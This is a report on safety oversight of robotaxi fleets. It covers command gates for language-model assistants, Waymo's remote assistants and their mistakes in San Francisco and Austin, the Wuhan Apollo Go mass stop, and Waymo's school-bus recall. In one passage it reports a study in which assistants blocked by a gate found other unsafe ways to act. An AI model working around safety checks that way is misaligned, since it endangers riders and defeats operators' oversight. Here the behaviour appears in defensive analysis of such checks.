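Individually permitted commands can combine into a harmful sequence. Suppose a gate allows riders to request a pullover at any time and to open a door whenever the car is parked. An assistant that misreads a conversation could request a pullover and then open the door on the traffic side, which the gate would allow only because the pullover had left the car parked.

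Some unsafe sequences are easy to guard against. If each command may change the temperature by at most three degrees, ten commands can change it by 30, so the limit should apply to the resulting temperature. Other sequences need rules about order. Liu and colleagues' program approves whole sequences and prevents the four-legged robot from leaving until the humanoid has finished loading it. Rafy tested only single commands. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that the guarantees of checks during operation generally cover one step or a short series of steps.

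Blocking can also leave a task half done. Suppose a dispatch assistant tries to move a rider from one car to another. The gate allows it to cancel the first car but refuses to let it book the second, because the second car's software is out of date, and the rider is left with no car. Checking the whole plan beforehand would catch this, and the robot program does so before it checks each step again. But an advance check can't catch facts that emerge later, such as the corrupted position. The assistant should book the second car before cancelling the first, so that the rider still has a car if the gate refuses either command.

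Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a gate blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions by assistants handling customer transactions. In most settings, the assistants still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to act. The reviewers give this single study little weight until others repeat it. It does show why an operator should count completed trips as well as blocked commands.

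The third difficulty is upkeep. Afroze and colleagues' scenarios distinguish four kinds of speaker, authenticated or not, and about six vehicle states. That gives about 48 combinations for each command, or about 576 for a 12-command list like Waymo's early one and 4,800 for a list of 100. Many combinations share a rule, but someone has to decide which ones, and review those decisions when the car gets a new door or the law changes. Liu and colleagues leave open how large handwritten lists can grow.

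Language models could also write the rules, as they do in Bouchekir and colleagues' system. But a wrong rule may be worse than a missing one, because the gate will enforce it every time. On one benchmark cited by Dantas and colleagues, models translated written requirements into a formal planning language correctly in only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of cases. Bouchekir and colleagues' system discards a rule's automatic commands if their values don't fit, but this wouldn't catch a rule that closed windows less than 20 per cent open when it should have closed those more than 20 per cent open. A person who knows the policy should approve each rule before it takes effect.

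One advantage of fixed rules is that a script can test them exhaustively. An operator can send the gate all 576 combinations after every change and compare each response with the approved one. The script should also send unlisted commands, impossible values and requests with no speed reading, all of which the gate should refuse.

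## Waymo's remote assistants: advice, override and error

A language model needs a command gate because it can be wrong, but so can the people who advise Waymo's cars. The cars send them questions when the software is unsure about a scene. In February 2026, about 70 of these remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants do not steer or brake, but on the available evidence, their wrong input has led a Waymo car to break traffic law at least twice.

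### What an assistant can do

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gave the fullest account of remote assistance in a letter to Senator Edward Markey on 17 February 2026. The ADS starts a session by sending a request, which Waymo's system assigns to a free assistant with the right certification. The assistant answers and then returns to a common pool. The simplest requests are checks on whether the car is empty or clean. In others, the assistant answers a question about the scene or suggests a path around an obstacle.

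The car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, and it keeps working on the problem in the meantime. McNamara says it resolves the "vast majority" of requests by itself before anyone answers.

Nobody watches a car continuously, so 70 people can serve 3,000 cars, or about 43 each. But help depends on the car detecting its own uncertainty. If it doesn't recognise the cones around a work zone, it can drive in without requesting help.

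One US-based group, the Event Response Team, has wider powers. It deals with collisions and police, and it has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A team member can prompt the car to creep forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of McNamara's letter, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

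How often the assistants intervene is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, states that all seven companies Markey asked refused to answer. Waymo's other figures do limit how much time the assistants could spend helping cars. Seventy assistants on duty at all times supply about 42 million seconds of work a week, while the cars make about 400,000 trips and drive about 4 million miles. The assistants can therefore spend at most about 106 seconds on the average trip, or 11 seconds per mile. The true figure is probably much lower, and an average can't show whether enough assistants are free when a whole fleet stops.

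### When the car may refuse

McNamara writes that the ADS can reject any suggestion and that Waymo designs it to refuse unsafe paths. The company tests this with every software release. In one of his examples, an assistant proposes a path and the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross it.

The car can check a path suggested by a remote assistant relatively easily. It can predict where it and a cyclist will be over the next few seconds and reject the path if they would collide, much as an independent checker tests a trajectory from the planner. Answers to factual questions are harder to check. If the car asks whether a traffic light is green because it can't determine this from its cameras, it has little to compare the answer with.

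Companies have planned better for remote assistants who don't answer than for those who answer wrongly. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that Aurora's driverless trucks must stay safe if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars also look for a place to pull over when the connection fails. A wrong answer sent over a working connection doesn't trigger either of these responses.

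### What the delay allows and rules out

Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between a car and its US centres, and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A round trip therefore takes roughly 300 or 500 milliseconds, plus the assistant's thinking time. McNamara says the whole process takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the table assumes five seconds.

| Time | Distance at 2 mph | At 25 mph | At 65 mph |
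|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ms (round trip, US centre) | 0.3 m | 3.4 m | 8.7 m |
| 500 ms (round trip, centre abroad) | 0.4 m | 5.6 m | 14.5 m |
| 5 s (with time to look and answer) | 4.5 m | 56 m | 145 m |

These delays are too long for an assistant to be relied on to avoid a collision, and Waymo agrees that the car must do this itself. They also make remote driving at normal speeds unattractive. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, though the office found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance. At 2 mph the car moves only about 30 centimetres during a round trip to a US centre, so the creeping tool is much easier to justify.

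The extra 200 milliseconds to the Philippines and back hardly matter when a remote assistant needs several seconds to look at a parked lorry. Markey's office seems to give the overseas delay too much weight for most requests. It has a better case against McNamara's claim that physical distance matters much less than network distance. Light in optical fibre takes about 60 milliseconds to travel the roughly 12,000 kilometres between the Philippines and Arizona, so distance probably explains much of the extra delay.

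Medians also leave out the worst delays, and Waymo's letter contains only medians. May Mobility, another robotaxi company, told Markey's office that its delay is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds and 500 milliseconds at worst. Zoox gave a worst case of 333 milliseconds.

Even over a fast connection, a remote assistant's answer can be out of date when it reaches the car. In five seconds, a child walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 7 metres, nearly two traffic lanes. The car therefore has to check the scene again before it acts, which Waymo says its cars do. A command gate similarly repeats its state check after a rider confirms.

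### The red light in San Francisco

One morning in January 2024, a Waymo that had stopped at an intersection in San Francisco started moving while its light was red. According to the company's report to the federal regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), the car then detected a moped on the cross street and braked to a stop. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car without touching it. Waymo reported no injuries.

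The narrative in the federal crash report doesn't mention a remote worker, so anyone who relied on it would have attributed this case to the software alone. A Forbes article of March 2024 attributed the error to "an incorrect command from a remote operator, as reported by Waymo". Koopman quotes the article in a footnote to *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*.

Neither account gives the car's question or the person's exact reply. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, treats the incident as a person telling the car the wrong colour for the light. If he is right, the car could have checked other evidence before it moved, such as whether cross traffic was still flowing. A direct data feed from the traffic signal would be better, where a city provides one.

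The car's collision avoidance worked, but too late to prevent the rider from falling. Like the driving-safety checkers that Tsai and Hariri tested, it didn't detect the rule violation.

### The school bus in Austin

The second case is much better documented. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law required oncoming traffic to stop, and an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to do so.

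Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, this time on the Waymo's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. Another car followed it, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not determined a cause. Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Both explanations are less likely because the assistant was in Michigan. Waymo requires all its assistants to hold a licence, and its US centres have the shorter delay. Knowing Texas law would not have helped much, because the question was about what the assistant could see. The picture may have been poor, or the assistant may have seen four cars drive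 past and concluded that the bus was not loading. The assistant may also have answered too quickly. Waymo measures its assistants on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage haste.

The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters report, appears to date the question and answer to 14 January. The NTSB's record dates them to 12 January and doesn't show whether an assistant took part in the later incident.

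Several checks might have caught the mistake. The Waymo had stopped correctly before it contacted the assistant, so its software had presumably detected some sign that the bus was loading. Waymo could require stronger evidence to cancel such a stop than to keep it. One assistant's "yes" would be enough to keep the car stopped, but a "no" would release it only if a second assistant agreed or the car's own sensors confirmed that the stop arms had folded in.

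If each assistant wrongly cleared a car to pass one loading bus in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would wrongly clear it to pass the same bus once in a million cases. The real gain would be smaller because both would see the same video. The car would wait a few more seconds behind the bus, and if both assistants wrongly told it to stay, it could leave when the bus did.

A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its cars over their behavior around stopped school buses. The recall updated the driving software, which cannot by itself correct a remote assistant's wrong answer.

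### Is an answer a form of driving?

Waymo says that its assistants give advice and the ADS drives. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, the company described an assistant's information as "just one additional input". Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal has also been one computer input among many for decades, and the person pressing it is still a driver.

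Koopman's main argument is a thought experiment about a vehicle on a fixed track, where the only decisions are when to stop and when to go. A person on board works the pedals and is plainly the driver. Koopman then moves that person to a remote centre and replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons. Next, he adds software that handles most traffic lights and asks the person only when it can't tell red from green. Finally, the company changes the person's job title from remote driver to remote assistant but keeps the same equipment. If pressing "go" at a red light made the person responsible before the title changed, Koopman sees no reason why they should not be responsible afterwards.

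Koopman concludes that anyone whose advice is very likely to change a vehicle's behaviour in a way that affects safety is in a real sense a driver. He argues that this person should owe a duty of care to other road users, and that the public needs answers about qualifications, licences and jurisdiction. He does not object to remote help itself and, like Miller (2026) in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, sees nothing shameful in a car that needs it.

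Koopman worries about who pays after a crash. If a person drove carelessly, a victim can sue for negligence, and the claim can extend to that person's employer. If only a machine drove, the victim has to show that the product was defective, which Koopman says is expensive and more likely to fail. But an assistant could owe a legal duty of care without being called a driver, since other workers can be negligent too. His case for accountability therefore doesn't depend on whether assistants count as drivers.

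In Austin, the car waited, sent a question to a remote assistant, and drove on after the assistant answered "No". It would almost certainly have stayed where it was if the answer had been "Yes". The assistant's answer therefore determined what the car did, and the car's ability to reject it made no difference. Koopman's argument is stronger on this point, and probably on the red light as well.

His further suggestion that a Waymo may drop to Level 2 during a session is less convincing, because a Level 2 driver has to supervise the road continuously, and in San Francisco the car braked for the moped by itself. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, proposes a different test in a comment published by Stanford CIS. Under his test, a car belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help, but Level 3 is arguably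 the better label if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. The Austin car passes because waiting was safe and legally required, so it would have done nothing wrong even if nobody had answered.

Waymo has the data to show how well its cars' ability to reject advice protects against assistants' errors. It logs every session and checks samples for correctness, so it could report how many wrong answers its cars received and what share they rejected. Its engineers could also test this directly by feeding deliberately wrong answers into the playbacks of real events that assistants already train on, then counting how often the car followed them.

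Markey had asked for every recorded crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo withheld the list as confidential business information. Waymo sent its letter five weeks after the Austin error, and the NTSB made that error public two weeks after that.

### What the auditors examined

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited the assistance programme in 2025 and separately audited Waymo's safety case programme. Waymo says the auditors reviewed training and working practices and spent several days observing operations on site. They confirmed that the programme follows a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. According to McNamara, they also reviewed cybersecurity and whether the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

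In its accounts of the audit, Waymo gives no error rate and no result for how cars respond to wrong advice. It mentions a visit to only one of its four facilities, and it doesn't say whether the auditors tested staffing for a sudden surge in requests.

The audit can't settle the dispute with Koopman, since it used the industry's definition as its standard. Interiano writes that Aurora "led the charge" in the consortium to define remote assistance as distinct from remote control. An auditor can confirm that Waymo's work fits the definition, but Koopman objects that the definition leaves out responsibility for a wrong answer.

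The training looks serious. Assistants must pass a test for each type of request before they handle live ones, and they requalify every six months. An assistant who makes a mistake is decertified immediately and must complete remedial training to be reinstated. These measures should lower the error rate, but even a low rate can produce a steady number of errors in a large fleet. Suppose the cars need one answer per 100 miles and the assistants are right 99.9 per cent of the time. At 4 million miles a week, that is 40,000 answers and 40 mistakes. Most would be harmless, such as a wrong report about a dirty seat, so Waymo would need to publish error rates by type of request to show how many could be dangerous.

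### Licences and California's rules

Waymo's assistants in the Philippines hold Philippine licences, and the company says it trains them on local road rules. No federal standard governs remote assistance. Markey's office found no other company where a substantial share of remote staff lack a US licence. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, had already asked the Transportation Department to look into the Philippine operation, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

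The rules California adopted in April 2026 cover licensing for remote staff, as TÜV Rheinland's *USA* notes. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the qualification and training requirements to cars in commercial service as well as those being tested. McNamara wrote his letter two months before the rules took effect and didn't explain in it how the staff in the Philippines would meet them.

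California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a company to describe its remote operations in the safety case it gives the department, including what triggers a session, what the assistant can see and how the company trains its staff. The company must report both the average and maximum delay, and describe how it tested that its operations can cope with them. The department should therefore receive the maximum delay, which Waymo left out of its letter.

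The same rules separate advice from driving less clearly than Waymo does. They count anyone who remotely performs even part of the driving task in real time as a remote driver. Their list of driving tasks includes recognising and classifying objects and events, which is arguably what the assistant in Austin was doing. The department probably wouldn't count that as remote driving, because its examples are braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear. The 2 mph tool is closer to remote driving, since a person uses it to start the car moving at a set steering angle.

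### People at the scene

A remote assistant can help after a crash. When a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries. But a police officer beside the car can see things the cameras miss, and has authority over the car that the assistant lacks.

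| Arrangement | Who starts it | What the person does | Can the car refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's remote assistance | The car | Answers a question or suggests a path | Yes |
| Waymo's 2 mph tool | The US response team, for a stopped car | Prompts the car forward at fixed steering angles | Waymo says it can refuse any unsafe guidance |
| Tesla's remote driving | Remote staff, as a last resort | Drives at up to 10 mph | The ADS must first grant access |
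| Police or firefighters at the car | The official | Moves the car, or has remote staff move it | Not once autonomous mode is off |

Tesla's reply to Markey says its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and that the software then caps the speed. Because staff can drive the car around an obstruction, delay matters more for Tesla than for Waymo, but Markey's office says Tesla gave no delay figures.

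AB 1777 lets officials have a car stopped or moved, and an earlier incident shows why stopping a car matters as much as moving it. In Stanford CIS's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*, Smith said he was surprised that nobody had ordered the car to halt so a roadside crew could take over. He blamed poor coordination between the car, the remote operator and the people on the ground.

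An officer who takes the wheel avoids the video link and the risk that someone far away misreads the scene. Responsibility is also clearer, because California's rules already define a person in physical control of a car outside autonomous mode as its driver. But the officer loses the car's automatic driving and needs to be certain that it is off. Companies must therefore publish instructions that tell first responders how to deactivate autonomous mode and confirm that they have done so. Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD had also reviewed its programme for first responders.

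If the officer instead asks remote staff to move the car, the instruction passes through a second person and then the ADS. "Back up" could mean two metres or twenty, and the remote operator may not see a fire hose behind the rear wheel. The operator should repeat the instruction with a direction and distance, and wait for the officer to confirm it before the car moves.

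## Wuhan and San Francisco: when a whole fleet stops

On 31 March 2026, about a hundred robotaxis stopped in traffic across Wuhan, in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. Three months earlier, Waymo's cars had blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut. Self-driving cars are meant to stop when their software cannot determine how to proceed safely, but in both cities the stopped cars became a hazard. A police officer can switch off one car's autonomous mode and drive it to the kerb, but cannot move a hundred cars at once.

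### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving calls about stalled Apollo Go cars at 8:57 pm, according to Zhang (2026) in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. The cars stood on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing, and other drivers had to steer around them. A traffic officer said 100 or more cars had stopped, according to the Reuters report *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, published in The Standard. Later estimates range from 80 to about 200. It is unclear what share of the Wuhan fleet stopped, or whether some cars kept driving.

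One passenger, Lu Guanggu, described his trip to Wang (2026) for *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. His car stopped on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road, while the app still showed the trip as active. Nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the reason. The doors would open, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. The 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

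HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* quotes a Mr Lu, apparently the same man, who describes lorries speeding past on both sides. He says the car drove itself to the shoulder at about 10 pm, and that police and an Apollo Go driver reached him at about 11. He also says he had been stuck for nearly two hours by 10 pm. If so, his car stopped well before the first call to the police, but he may have misjudged the time.

The help buttons worked for some passengers but not others. One passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another got through in under 20 seconds and got out of the car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). That passenger's screen had shown that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten.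 Staff may be able to reach one stopped car that quickly, but not a hundred.

Police reported no injuries. Videos show other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars, but there is no official count of these collisions.

### What made the cars stop?

The police gave only a preliminary finding, a likely "system failure", and said the investigation was continuing.

iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy", a programmed response meant to bring a car to a minimal risk condition. In this case, the cars stopped on the spot. iFeng gives no source for this explanation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software, but he inferred this from so many cars stopping together.

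NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, relaying Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a third account, a preliminary conclusion that Baidu engineers had ordered cars to stop where they were in order to collect data. Carscoops (2026) attributes the claim to a single unnamed source.

Baidu has not publicly explained the cause, and the official findings also appear to be unpublished. Baidu's customer service told passengers the network was at fault, which fits the lost-contact account, but call-centre staff may have known little that night. A Wuhan transport official promised on 2 April that the city would publish its findings, and NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. In late July, Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause. FintecDaily wrote on 5 September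 that Apollo Go still had not disclosed it.

The remedy depends on which of the two detailed accounts is correct. If the cars lost contact, Baidu has to change what a car does without a connection. If engineers sent the command, the cars' connection was working, but the system lacked a command gate. An allowlist could reasonably include "stop where you are" for a car in a depot, but on an elevated road the gate should block that command or replace it with "pull over at the next safe place". A gate could also limit how many cars receive such a command at once. Operators still need a way to stop the whole fleet, for example after a dangerous software update, but using it could require a second person's approval.

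Lu's experience is relevant under either account. He told Wang that his car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded, so it could evidently still steer and find the shoulder. It could have done the same an hour earlier, unless the fault had also disabled its driving and somebody had just repaired it.

Another passenger's account in HK01 supports this. A Ms Zhou says her car warned of a problem as soon as she got in, drove for more than ten minutes anyway, and then stopped on an elevated road. If she is right, the car had time to pull over before it reached a place where she couldn't safely get out.

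### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A power outage is the undisputed cause of the San Francisco stoppage. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at intersections and failed to cross, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve.

Waymo explains why in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes also requested confirmation from a remote assistant. When thousands of signals failed together, the requests came faster than staff could answer them. Waymo acknowledges that the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

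The company had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small, and says they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This shows that the software could usually handle them, but the count doesn't give a success rate because Waymo does not say how many crossings involved a long wait or how many cars got stuck. As the jams grew and officials asked residents to stay off the streets, the company paused service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves.

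Waymo's main change afterwards was a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections with less hesitation. The update should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes some human checks. Information about a regional power cut doesn't show what is happening at a particular intersection, and police were directing traffic at some of them that Saturday. A car that applies the four-way-stop rule without a human check could drive against an officer's signal. The following November, Waymo issued a recall over officers directing traffic.

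### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail together because they depend on the same thing. In San Francisco, the cars shared a power grid and a pool of assistants. In Wuhan, they shared either a connection to the cloud or a source of commands.

Figures for individual cars can leave this risk out entirely. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has to stop in traffic once in 1,000 hours of driving and is cleared in 15 minutes. If the stops are independent, the fleet has one an hour, and an average of 0.25 cars are stopped at any moment. The chance of finding at least five stopped at once is about 1 in 150,000. An operator could confirm these numbers over millions of miles and still not know how likely one server fault is to stop a hundred cars.

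A stop that is acceptable for one car can also become unacceptable when many cars stop at once, even if the risk to each car stays the same. If each car standing in a fast lane has a 3 per cent chance of being hit before someone moves it, the chance of at least one collision among 100 such cars is about 95 per cent.

In practice each car probably is worse off, because the stops interfere with one another. One stopped car on a three-lane road leaves two lanes open, but three stopped side by side block the road, and the tow truck gets stuck behind them. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026) reports that the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr drew this lesson from Wuhan, concluding that a stop can be the correct response for the individual car and also a new danger for the city's traffic.

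Industry sources quoted in The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, defended the Wuhan stops as a deliberate safety measure triggered by a self-check. That may accurately describe how each car worked, but it doesn't justify designing the same response into every car without considering what happens when they all stop at once.

A backup helps only if the fault that disables the main system doesn't disable the backup too. A second computer in each car is no protection if both computers stop the car when they lose contact with the cloud. The signallers' check on the Cambrian line failed for the same reason. In Wuhan, the emergency calls may have depended on the same connection as the cars, or too many people may have called at once. Either way, passengers lost their means of getting help when the cars stopped.

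### Seventy assistants and a thousand requests

Waymo later gave a figure of about 70 assistants on duty, which can illustrate the queue in San Francisco. It has not said how many were working during the power cut or how many requests they received.

Suppose 1,000 cars ask for help at the same moment, each request takes one minute, and no car moves until it gets an answer. Seventy assistants clear 70 requests a minute:

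1,000 / 70 ≈ 14.3 minutes

The first 70 cars get an answer within a minute. The average car waits nearly seven minutes before anyone looks at its request, and the last few wait 14 minutes. On an ordinary day, when requests are spread out, the same 70 people could answer 4,200 an hour with hardly any queue.

A power cut lasts for hours, so after a car gets an answer, it soon reaches another dark signal and may send another request. The next table keeps the same assumptions but spreads the requests evenly over time.

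| Driving time between requests | Cars standing still at any moment (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 32 |
| 20 minutes | 48 |
| 10 minutes | 300 |
| 5 minutes | 650 |

The jump between 20 and 10 minutes comes from the limit of 70 answers a minute. While requests stay below the limit, the only cars standing still are those being helped at that moment. Once requests exceed it, a queue forms and grows until so few cars are still moving that they generate no more than 70 requests a minute. An operator watching the system on a normal day would see no sign of how close it was to the limit.

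About 91 assistants could handle a request every ten minutes without a queue, but finding 21 more trained people within minutes of a power cut would be hard. Waymo's approach is to make the cars request help less often, which takes effect across the fleet at once. This works only for causes the company has prepared for, and an earthquake or a faulty map update could fill the queue with other kinds of requests.

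The order in which remote assistants answer requests also matters. According to the analysis published by Stanford CIS, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, and the jam might clear only if particular cars moved first. If five cars stand in line and the front car's request is last in the queue, the other four still can't move after their requests are answered. This is hard to notice when remote assistants handle each car as a separate case. A better system would put the front car first and, when ten cars at one junction send the same request, let an assistant answer once for all of them. However, a wrong answer would then reach all ten cars.

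Physical help runs short even sooner. California's SB 1246 will require technicians, but ten of them, each taking half an hour per car, would need five hours to clear a hundred cars.

### Suspension, permit freeze and return

Apollo Go suspended service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. That month, central government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxi programmes and told local governments to review their safety oversight.

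China also stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities, but other operators kept their existing services running. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*.

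Halting growth makes some sense as a response to a common-cause failure, because the same fault stops more cars in a larger fleet. But the halt also held back companies that don't use Baidu's systems, and it did nothing about the cars already in service.

The national review ended in late June, and permits resumed gradually in some cities, according to Bloomberg's July report. From early July, Wuhan residents posted videos of Apollo Go cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers inside. By 3 August, people could reportedly order rides in three districts: Hanyang, Caidian and the economic development zone. FintecDaily describes this as a cautious, partial return that avoids the busy centre. It also reports that users in Caidian could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car.

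Keeping to quieter roads is a rollback to narrower limits. It should reduce the harm from another mass stop because there is less traffic to block. It is harder to judge whether a mass stop has become less likely while the cause and the repairs remain undisclosed.

### China's new standard

China was already drafting a mandatory safety standard for automated driving when the cars stopped. iFeng's July article reports that the draft completed on 16 June requires the automated driving system to respond reasonably by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The system may not leave the problem to remote staff.

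Regulators approved the final standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the industry ministry's announcement in Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). It covers Level 4 systems and Level 3 systems, which still need a person ready to take over. It requires an ADS to drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person, and sets requirements for when a minimal risk strategy starts and how the car carries it out. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026) lists a Baidu company among the drafters. It is unclear whether the final standard keeps the clause on local handling in the wording iFeng reported.

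If it did, much depends on what counts as "reasonable". A generous reading would allow what happened in Wuhan, because stopping in a live lane is a response the car makes by itself. A stricter reading would require the car to leave the traffic first whenever it can still drive. On an elevated road at 60 km/h, a car would reach an exit three kilometres ahead in three minutes. It might miss a new road closure in that time, but that seems a much smaller risk than standing among lorries for an hour.

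The clause would also not cover a stop that Baidu's own engineers ordered, because communication would have been working normally. A fallback could also pass a test of one car at a time but fail in a fleet. To find that weakness, a tester would have to cut the connection to a hundred simulated cars on the same ring road and count how many were still blocking a lane ten minutes later.

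## School buses: a software fix that regulators are re-examining

Cars in a fleet share software, so one faulty update can cause the same error in thousands of them. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do, and some of the cars began driving past stopped school buses. Waymo says it had corrected the fault on every affected car by 17 November 2025. Almost a year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the correction had worked.

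### The Atlanta video and the Austin cameras

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away along the other side, past the stop arm.

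A local television station broadcast video of the incident, and NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible.

The video led Austin's school district to check the cameras on its own buses. Its drivers had not reported any Waymos, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the footage showed violations going back to the first week of classes in August. By 20 November the district had counted 19, an average of 1.5 a week. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo that day, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), described a car passing a bus while a student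 was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving in the city from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

Five of the 19 violations happened after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. But the rollout ran from 5 to 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations happened on the 14th, so some or all of the cars in those five violations may still have had the old software. Waymo could check this in its own records, but the district could not.

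On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during school hours, had a fix and planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service during those hours (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Axios, 2025).

### The fault Waymo described

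NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December, explains the error. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the August update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

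Those features were already in the software, but Waymo says they caused this behaviour only after the prediction method changed. Engineers who tested only the new method might have found it better than the old one and still missed the problem.

The first event that Waymo attributes to the fault also happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then carried on. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee ordered a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. The recall covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

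This fault may not explain all the incidents. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents in Atlanta since May, which, with Austin's 19, brings the total to 25. Some of the other 13 may have had the same cause without leading to a citation. The August update reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, so it is unlikely to explain any Atlanta incident in May or the Austin violations in the first week of classes. The older software probably had trouble with school buses too.

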